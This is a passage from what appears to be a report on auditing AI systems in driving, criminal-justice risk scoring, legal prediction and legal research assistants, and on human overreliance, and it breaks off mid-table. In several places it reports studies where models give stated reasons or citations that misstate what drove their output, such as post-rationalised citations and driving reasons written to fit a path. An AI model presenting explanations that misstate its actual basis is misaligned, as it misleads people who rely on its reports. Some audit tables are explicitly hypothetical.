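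De Haan and colleagues ran experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one network the previous action as an extra input, for example as a small number on the game screen, and compared it with a network without it. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played the game.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then try different subsets in the game and keep those that earned the highest rewards. Because $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets, they fitted a simple model to the rewards instead of trying every subset. On the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts. The method needs inputs that separate one factor from another, and they had not tested it on realistic driving. Testing bad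 subsets would also require a simulator.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence from driving in a realistic video game. They compared two networks, only one of which received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

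De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion. The results fit that explanation, but the collision counts vary widely between runs, and nobody edited the past positions to find out how the network used them. Poorer driving with an extra input could have other causes.

Covering the dashboard does not remove every such cue either. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes networks that infer their previous action from a series of past images and repeat it. An auditor cannot just delete the past images, because they also show how fast other road users are moving. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that causally confused systems have low error on recordings but perform poorly once their own actions affect what happens next. A developer's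 score on recorded drives is therefore weak evidence of safe driving, however large the recording.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Several driving models from 2025 and 2026 write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they produce a path. These vision-language-action (VLA) models combine camera images, text and driving in one system.

The reasons given in the training data may be doubtful, because people rarely explain their driving as they drive. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) infers what the driver did from a recorded drive, then uses vision-language models to choose the reason that best fits the action and the scene. The paper acknowledges that the same movement can have different causes. A model trained on such data learns to write plausible explanations of human driving, which may not match what the driver was thinking or what the model itself computes.

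Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasons affect the path. They kept the images the same, edited the model's written reason and had the model produce a new path. Some edits reversed the decision, for example from passing a truck on the left to passing it on the right. Others deleted the reason altogether. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted that effect:

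$$\Delta = d(\text{edited}) - d(\text{paraphrased})$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the new path and the original one. To put the results on a common scale, they divided them by the change in path when the model's cameras went blank. They also checked whether the original path ended on the side, left or right, given in the unedited reason.

| Model and test set | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on stated side |
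|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | −1% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path nearly always agreed with its stated direction, but deleting the reason moved the path more than rewriting the decision did. This may be because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction that determines both the reason and the path. If so, their agreement would not show that the reason caused the path. An auditor could test this by changing the instruction and the reason separately.

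NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models responded more to the content of the reason, but their paths ended on the stated side only about half the time. This measure may be too strict, because some of the stated manoeuvres are small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it was heading. Measuring the path relative to the lane would be fairer.

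Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and driving are only weakly coupled. This conclusion looks stronger than it is because they compare effects with that of blanking every camera, an extreme change that makes almost any other effect look small. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved the end of its path about 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which could matter a great deal on a narrow street.

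The researchers also used software to erase from the images an object that the model had named in its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections. This produced 425 test cases across three models. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased object, but the new path did not always follow the new reason. An auditor who repeats this test should also erase objects that the reason did not mention, as a control.

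*CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models reasons for emergency braking, turning or accelerating hard in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either its camera images or a record of its own recent motion. The study found no measurable effect of the reason on Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a modest one. The difference may arise because Manalu and colleagues edited reasons the model had written for that scene. In both studies, the camera images mattered far more than the text.

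Developers are trying to make driving models' stated reasons match their actions more closely. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reports that some developers train models with rewards for agreement between the two, and others use monitors that reject a path that conflicts with the stated reason. Agreement makes the stated reason more useful for predicting what the car will do. The reason may still misstate why the model chose the path, because a model can earn the reward by choosing a path and then writing a reason to fit it.

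The same paper describes Alpamayo-R1 as trained with such a reward, but Manalu and colleagues say the version they tested had only supervised training. A developer could therefore cite one version's training to support another version's explanations.

### Where explanations fit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. For example, the claim that a planner yields to pedestrians at marked crossings depends on claims that perception detects them, prediction forecasts their movement and the planner brakes in time. Closed-loop tests would supply most of the evidence.

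Interpretability evidence can support the inference that a system will behave in untested scenes as it did in tested ones. Suppose the planner stops correctly at all 500 simulated crossings. If it also stops when the auditor erases the painted stripes, and keeps going when the auditor erases the pedestrian, the auditor has more reason to expect it to stop for a pedestrian on a street where the paint has worn away.

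The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) describes how to build such an argument for a machine learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the York programme that developed AMLAS, Ward suggests using explanations at several of these stages. They can reveal gaps in the data, influence the choice of model and help find the cause of a flaw during verification. After deployment, explanations of individual decisions can help accident investigators. Ward treats interpretability mainly as a way to confirm other properties, such as robustness, and it serves the same purpose in the crossing example.

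UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and its interaction with people. It lists topics that the safety case must address but lets developers choose their technology and set their own performance targets. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from 2024, covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring over the system's life for AI in road vehicles. Under either document, a developer could submit an attribution or an edit test as evidence for a particular claim, but heat maps would not be enough without an argument connecting them to safety.

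A safety case can be well structured and still be wrong. If an assessor accepts a heat map as evidence that the planner "understands" pedestrians, every weakness in the heat map also weakens the safety case. Assessors should ask which claims in the case would fail if the explanation turned out not to reflect how the planner works. If none would, the explanation does not support the case.

### Why explanations cannot establish a low crash rate

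Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the distance without a death that would show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse is

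$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death during the test would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Fleets are much larger now: Waymo says it operates about 3,000 driverless taxis in the United States, according to Investor.bg's 2026 Bulgarian news report *Европа ускорява внедряването на автономни коли*. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about two and a half years. But estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet 80 years. Companies also update their software, and it is unclear how many of the miles driven before each update still count. Companies can measure the rate of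 less serious crashes much sooner because those crashes are more frequent.

Explanations of a planner's decisions cannot replace missing test miles. Suppose an auditor edits 1,000 independent, representative crossing scenes and finds that the planner responded to the pedestrian every time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of such scenes in which the planner relies on something else. This bound does not measure how often the car meets such scenes, or how often it responds to the pedestrian but still brakes too late. It is also far too loose to help estimate the rate of an event that happens once in 92 million miles.

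An explanation of a planner's behavior can affect how much its safe mileage counts as evidence. If edits show that the planner relies on painted stripes, a million safe miles in a city with fresh paint are poor evidence that it will drive safely in a city without fresh paint.

### Current rules for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) summarises the requirements. A system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must present a safety case, run a safety management system, use credible tests, monitor its vehicles in service and install a data recorder. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving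 cars*.

According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft contained no numerical performance thresholds and required no particular technology. Authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests to support a manufacturer's claims. They could therefore request an edit test of a planner, but the draft leaves much to their judgement. Guidance on what evidence to accept was still in draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a separate UN reference document on AI in vehicles as due in June 2027.

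The required data recorder would help with an investigation like the one in Tempe. Sidley notes that manufacturers must supply information for interpreting the recordings. But an investigator would also need the sensor data and the exact model version to compute attributions afterwards, and a log of safety-related events may not contain either.

In the European Union, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Rules from 2022 allow driverless vehicles for specific uses in limited numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules from 24 March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the limit on numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

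In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. When Sidley published its analysis in March 2026, there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems, and state rules differed. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would give the national road safety agency more authority over these vehicles. The United States supported the UN rules, but they do not automatically change US law, and Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not adopt their text.

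### What audits of robotaxi operators covered

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has published accounts of several reviews by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. The first review Waymo announced (Waymo, 2024) covered how the company works with police and other emergency services. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), it included closed-course tests in which TÜV SÜD confirmed that the car could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an accident scene. These tests examined the car's behaviour, but only in one kind of situation.

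Waymo (2025) reported two further audits. In the audit of Waymo's safety case programme, TÜV SÜD read the company's policies on writing claims and selecting evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. It found that the programme conformed to an industry guide and to ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. In the audit of remote assistance, in which a human agent gives a car extra information about a confusing scene, TÜV SÜD reviewed training and practice and spent several days on site.

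These were audits of procedure, and a company can follow a sound process for selecting evidence and still reach a wrong conclusion about its planner. Waymo does not mention TÜV SÜD testing the driving model's decisions, what those decisions depend on, or the crash rate. Waymo decides whether its cars are ready by applying its own twelve acceptance criteria, described in *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

All of this comes from Waymo's own announcements or coverage of them, and a company is unlikely to publicise an audit it failed. By Lam and colleagues' standard, a reader would also need to know who paid for the audits and what safeguards protected the auditor's independence.

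An outside auditor could supply some of the missing evidence without seeing the model's weights. The auditor would choose scenes recorded on streets where the operator's vehicles drive, including near misses. The operator would run the current planner on them in a closed-loop simulator while the auditor watched. The auditor would then erase the pedestrian, the crossing or an irrelevant parked car, and compare when the planner braked in the original and edited scenes.

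## Auditing legal analysis systems

Failures of legal software are harder to see than a driving system's collision, because competent lawyers can disagree about the right answer and a result that looks sensible can still be unlawful if it is based on a prohibited ground.

Software for legal analysis comes in at least three kinds. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and a judge may see it before deciding on bail or a sentence. An outcome predictor uses a description of the facts to estimate how a court will rule. A research assistant answers legal questions or drafts documents. An auditor can compare risk scores with later arrests, predictions with judgments, and an assistant's statements with the sources it cites.

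### Why a cause of an output is not a legal reason

In Wisconsin, a judge misuses the power to sentence by failing to explain the reasoning behind a sentence or by relying on clearly irrelevant or improper factors. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin stated these rules in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a case about a secret risk score.

An attribution measures how much an input influenced an output, regardless of whether the law allows that input to count. The Loomis opinion quotes an example from Wisconsin's corrections department. A young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high score for violence despite never having committed a violent offence. An attribution showing that youth and unemployment contributed most to that score might describe the software correctly, but it would not justify a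 longer sentence.

A precedent can justify an AI research assistant's advice without having influenced it. An audit therefore has to check justification and influence separately. A lawyer can use the law and the facts to judge whether a stated reason supports the result, without access to the model. To find out whether a factor influenced the result, the auditor has to test the model. If the law forbids the factor, its influence is a serious fault however good the written reasons are.

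### What Eric Loomis could check

Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. He scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

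Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the accuracy of information the judge had used against him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed, reasoning that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record in his report, which included 12 earlier arrests. The court said he could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

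Loomis could therefore find errors in the inputs but not in the calculation. He contended that COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor. The state replied that the tool assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. An auditor who could run COMPAS and see its raw scores could probably have settled this dispute quickly by changing the recorded gender and running it again. If the state was right, the raw score would stay the same and only the final rating could change.

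The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. The scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Several of these warnings concern missing evidence that an audit would have supplied.

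Requiring independent reasons helps to ensure that a sentence is justified, but it cannot show what influenced the judge. At the original hearing, the sentencing judge listed the COMPAS risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation. He later stated that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court found that he had given the scores little or no weight. His statement has to be taken on trust because nobody can repeat his decision with the scores removed, whereas an auditor can rerun a model without them and check whether its output changes.

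### What later arrests showed

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters at the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS from its results. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, matched them with criminal records and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. None of this required access to the model. The table covers the black and white defendants among the 7,214 people in the main comparison and counts medium and high scores as "higher risk".

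| Result | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first two rows look like clear evidence of unfairness to black defendants. The third looks much fairer, since a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's conclusions using its own definition of fairness. The measures conflict because of a simple relationship between them:

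$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, and FPR, FNR and PPV are the percentages in the table's first, second and third rows. In ProPublica's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a new score had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups, it would still wrongly rate as higher risk 46% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 28% of the white defendants who did not. An audit of outcomes can measure this gap, but which kind of equality matters is a legal question.

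The data have weaknesses too. They record new arrests rather than new crimes, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the records overstate their reoffending. ProPublica found errors in matching people to their records in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Too many or too few reoffenders in the data would distort the third row more than the first two, which count reoffenders and non-reoffenders separately.

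ProPublica also tried to show what influenced the score. In a regression that controlled for age, gender, criminal record and later offending, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk rating. Claims about what influenced the score are much harder to support from outside the system.

### Reconstructing a secret formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out parts of the formula from public data. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score is a weighted sum of components, including the defendant's age. If so, each extra year of age should lower the score by the same amount.

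Rudin and colleagues tested Northpointe's documentation by looking for people with no known criminal history whose first arrest was the current one. If the documentation is accurate, these people should have the lowest possible score for their age, and their scores should fall along a straight line. Instead the scores followed a curve, with each year lowering the general score by an estimated 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 from then until 50, and 0.021 after that. A computer program produces the scores, so random error is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that the documentation was at least misleading, although it depends on assumptions that only Northpointe could confirm.

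The researchers then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict what was left. Their best model had a typical error of 0.506 points with the defendant's race as an input and 0.520 without it. They took the small difference as a sign that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion is less secure. If black defendants make up about half of the sample, a fixed difference of about 0.24 points between them and everyone else could produce the whole improvement. The researchers estimate that about four years of age makes the same difference for a defendant under 33. The researchers also did not have the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse, some of which could act as proxies for race.

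Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica's regression for assuming that age has a linear effect. ProPublica's published regression table uses three age bands instead, but the objection still partly applies because the middle band groups 26-year-olds with 44-year-olds, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger. Some of what looked like an effect of race could therefore be an effect of age, but neither side could prove its case without the formula.

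Secrecy also makes it hard for a defendant to correct a mistake. Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole because of a COMPAS score calculated from a wrong entry, which he noticed only afterwards. He could point to the error but could not show that it had changed his score. The court in Loomis's case treated the chance to check the answers as a safeguard, but it was not enough for Rodríguez. Rerunning the software with the corrected answer would have shown whether the error had affected his score.

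Mistakes of this kind may be common. COMPAS uses 137 variables, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of defendants would have at least one wrong entry. Rudin and colleagues argue that simple formulas based on age and past crimes, which a defendant could recalculate by hand, predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does.

### Shortcuts in predicting human rights judgments

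Outcome predictors can learn shortcuts from the way courts write. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies models that read the facts of a case and predict whether the court found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Court staff write the statement of facts while the case is under way but finalise it only after the court has decided, so the wording can give away the outcome.

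In one dataset, 3,549 training cases were labelled "non-violation". The court had rejected 2,608 of these as inadmissible without considering their merits, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. The facts in nearly all inadmissible cases open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other cases this information is in a separate section, which the dataset leaves out. As a result, the word "represented" appears in 68% of the non-violation cases and only 17% of the violation cases. Paragraph numbers also indicate the outcome, because they start lower in the inadmissible cases.

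To find such words, Santosh and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict the outcome from individual words, removed the words it used, trained another tree on what remained, and repeated the process. One of the researchers, an expert on the court, then reviewed the removed words. She counted a word as legally relevant if it could be part of legal reasoning by itself. For the violation task, she rejected "represented", "national", "lawyer" and five others.

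Reading a list of words takes an expert far less time than marking up hundreds of judgments, so an auditor could easily copy this method. However, the results depend on the expert. In another task she rejected "religious" because she considered freedom the relevant legal idea, and another lawyer might have kept it. The method also finds only shortcuts that show up in single words. The researchers found two other distractions, the length of the text and the country accused, by studying the data.

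Two edits confirmed that the neural networks used these shortcuts. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case flipped the prediction, though Santosh and colleagues do not report how often. Removing the paragraph numbers from the test cases cut the original model's score from 81 to 51 out of 100. Guessing would score about 50 if both outcomes were equally common. A model trained without the numbers scored 83. It relied on other signals, but its score does not show whether they were relevant facts or more shortcuts.

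To discourage the remaining shortcuts, the researchers used adversarial training. Additional networks try to work out the country, the length of the text and the rejected words from the main model's internal representation of a case. Training rewards the main model for predicting the outcome and penalises it when these networks succeed:

$$\min_{F,\,C} \; L\bigl(C(F(x)),\, y\bigr) - \sum_k \lambda_k\, L\bigl(D_k(F(x)),\, y_k\bigr)$$

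$F$ turns the text $x$ into the internal representation, $C$ predicts the outcome $y$, and $D_k$ is trained to recover the distraction $y_k$. $L$ measures error, and $\lambda_k$ sets how strongly training discourages each distraction.

Santosh and colleagues then used integrated gradients to rank the paragraphs by their influence on the prediction and compared the ranking with the paragraphs legal experts had marked as relevant. If an expert marked ten paragraphs and four of them were among the model's top ten, the score for that case was 40%.

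| Task | Random ranking | Original model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the court find any violation? | 28% | 30% | 34% |
| Which articles did the applicant invoke? | 37% | 39% | 45% |
| Which articles did the court find violated? | 37% | 40% | 46% |
| Which did it find violated, given those invoked? | 37% | 41% | 45% |

The original models agreed with the experts barely more than chance would predict. Correction improved agreement on every task, but the experts still had not marked most of the models' top paragraphs. The test sets were small, with 25 cases for the first task and 50 for the others, so each figure has a standard error of about three points.

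A low match between the paragraphs highlighted by integrated gradients and those chosen by experts does not prove that a model relies on something improper. Integrated gradients may measure the model's reliance inaccurately, or the experts may have left out relevant paragraphs. Nobody had measured how closely experts agree with one another, so the highest match a model could reasonably reach is unknown. A perfect match would not show legal reasoning, because a model can pick out the right paragraphs without applying the right rule to them. The word and number edits are much stronger evidence because they show directly that the predictions depended on features with no legal meaning.

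An auditor should also ask what a model that predicts judgments will be used for. A lawyer deciding whether to bring a case needs a prediction before the court rules. Testing a model on descriptions of the facts that court staff finalised after the decision does not show that it can make such a prediction.

### Four checks on a citation

A research assistant's source citations are easier to audit than a risk score, because anyone can look them up. The auditor can check four things:

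1. The cited source exists, down to the page or paragraph.
2. It is still good law, meaning that no later court or legislature has overturned the relevant point.
3. It supports the statement that cites it.
4. It influenced the statement.

A lawyer can carry out the first three checks without touching the model. The fourth concerns the model's computation and requires an experiment.

In a hypothetical audit, a law firm collects 100 of a legal analysis system's answers to questions from the firm's lawyers. The auditor picks one citation at random from each answer, so that one bad search cannot affect several citations in the sample.

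| Check | Citations tested | Failed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 100 | 3 | 97 |
| Still good law | 97 | 5 | 92 |
| Supports the statement | 92 | 14 | 78 |
| Influenced the statement | 78 | 12 | 66 |

A search of a legal database shows that three of the cases the assistant cited do not exist. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case, flags others. A lawyer has to read those, because a court may have overruled a case on one point but not on others. The lawyer finds that five are no longer good law on the point for which the assistant cited them.

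The third check takes the most work. Ideally, two lawyers read each passage separately and record where they disagree. Typical failures are a case that discusses the right subject but decides a narrower question, and a passage that reports the losing side's argument.

For the fourth check, the auditor reruns each question after reversing the meaning of the cited passage, to see whether the assistant's statement changes. As controls, the auditor also reruns the question with an unrelated passage changed and with nothing changed. In 12 cases, reversing the cited passage does not change the assistant's answer.

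The developer could truthfully advertise that 97% of the citations are real, but a lawyer who relies on them needs to know that only 78% passed the first three checks. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% failure rate runs from about 15% to 31%. Auditors should report the result of each check separately because the failures have different remedies. Software could block citations that match nothing in the database, but a database lookup will not catch a real case that does not support the statement.

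These checks cover only what the assistant chose to cite. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe an answer to a question about how long a character in a novel spends in a coma. The answer has several citations for the book's title but none for the length of the coma. Extra citations like these raise an assistant's average score, so the auditor should also check whether the statement each answer most depends on has a citation. An experienced lawyer should check whether the answer omits important cases that go against the client's position.

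### Stanford's test of commercial tools

Several companies have claimed to solve the problem of invented citations with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools on more than 200 legal questions, with GPT-4 for comparison. They registered their plan in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

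The commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two commercial tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, meaning that it did not address the question or did not cite proper support. A tool can keep its hallucination rate down by giving incomplete answers, so an auditor should report the rate of incomplete answers too.

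The researchers designed the questions partly to expose weaknesses, so everyday questions might produce fewer errors. The percentages describe whole answers and are not comparable with the per-citation rate in the invented audit. They apply to the products as they were in 2024, so a firm choosing a tool now should run its own questions through the current version.

Two of the errors show why the checks need care. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that does not exist. The rules are real, so a check of the title alone would have passed the citation. In a trial before the main study, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Magesh and colleagues explain that search software mostly looks for similar text, and an overruled case can resemble the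 question as closely as the case that replaced it.

The companies also made different kinds of claims. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true if every link led to a real document, even if some documents did not support the statements citing them. Casetext said controls limited its assistant, CoCounsel, to answering from known and reliable sources. This is a claim about what influences the answers, and only the fourth check can test it.

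### Correct citations that the model did not use

A language model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model that learned the answer in training may cite a retrieved page that states it. The citation looks the same as one from a model that took its answer from the page. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

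Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with an additional control and found a lower rate of unfaithful citations, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers. These agents post-rationalised about as often as the model they started from, and one did so slightly more often. A developer who shows that training made an assistant more accurate has therefore shown little about whether it uses the sources it cites.

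Neither study tested legal research tools. The rates could be higher for famous cases, which appear many times in a model's training data, and lower for obscure cases that the model has to look up. An auditor could sample the two groups separately.

Some products find their citations only after the model has written the answer. Wallat and colleagues note that such citations are unfaithful by design, so an auditor should ask the developer how the product adds citations before testing it. If the model reads the documents first, the auditor needs to be able to alter them. A public chat window does not allow this, so the developer would have to provide a test version. As with deletion tests on images, removing one document may not change the answer because another makes the same point. In that case, the auditor should change every retrieved passage that makes the point.

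A lawyer who is about to file a brief may not care how the assistant found a case, because a case that exists, is good law and supports the argument is a sound legal reason either way. The fourth check matters to a firm that wants to know whether the assistant will remain reliable when the law changes. An assistant that answers from memory may keep stating the old rule and cite whatever recent case looks closest. The auditor can test for this by asking questions on which a court changed the law after the model's training ended, and counting how often the assistant retrieves the new decision but still states the old rule.

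## Whether explanations help people catch errors

A law firm might accept an AI research assistant that gets 22% of its citations wrong if lawyers check every citation before filing a brief. Hospitals expect doctors to notice a fracture detector's mistakes, and companies that test driverless cars expect a safety driver to take over when the planner fails. Developers often offer explanations to help people make these checks. An auditor cannot infer from an explanation's faithfulness whether it helps, because that depends on how people use it. For example, a doctor may find a faithful heat map too hard to interpret but still notice a fracture because of a crude one.

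*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes a range of ways to check human oversight. The simplest is a checklist, which might cover whether the hospital has trained its staff and given them the authority to overrule the system. The most demanding is an experiment in which staff monitor the system for a set period while the auditor records which errors they detect and whether they override them correctly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that effective oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. A checklist provides little evidence about the detectability of errors or the overseer's capability.

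### Testing people and the system together

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to an AI system. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output.

To measure both, the auditor randomly assigns people to three groups. The first works alone, the second sees the system's output, and the third sees the output with an explanation. All three judge the same cases, including some the system gets wrong. The auditor then scores their judgments separately for the cases the system got right and those it got wrong.

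In a hypothetical test, doctors look for fractures on 200 X-rays, and the detector is right about 180 of them. The table gives the average number of correct diagnoses per doctor.

| Group | Detector right (180) | Detector wrong (20) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 144 (80%) | 14 (70%) | 79% |
| With the detector's output | 162 (90%) | 10 (50%) | 86% |
| With output and heat map | 171 (95%) | 6 (30%) | 88.5% |

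The heat map raises average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, but doctors who see it catch 6 of the detector's 20 errors, compared with 10 for doctors who see only the output. Doctors working alone got 6 of the same 20 cases wrong, so not every wrong diagnosis in the other groups is due to overreliance.

The average also depends on how often the detector is right:

$$\text{accuracy} = qR + (1-q)W$$

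Here $q$ is the share of cases the detector gets right, $R$ is the doctors' accuracy on those cases, and $W$ is their accuracy on the rest. The heat map raises $R$ by 5 points and lowers $W$ by 20, so it improves the doctors' overall accuracy only if $q$ is above 80%. At a hospital where the detector was right 75% of the time and doctors behaved the same way, the heat map would lower their accuracy from 80% to about 79%.

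Some studies cannot detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only correct advice, so following the advice was always the right choice. An auditor who fills a test with errors to save time may make people more watchful than they would be at work. How often people see the system's output may also matter. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who follow a risk score more closely as they see scores on more of their cases. The test should therefore match normal use in how often the system errs and how often people see its output, even though rare errors require more participants.

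A fourth group could receive deliberately wrong explanations as a control, like the mismatched evidence in Yoo's test of audit reports. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small version of this, in which researchers shuffled the contributions assigned to each feature in 10 cases without telling the clinicians.

### Heat maps and biased models

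In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions, chest X-rays and test results of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it, three using predictions from a standard model and three using predictions from a deliberately biased one. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps as well as predictions.

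Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
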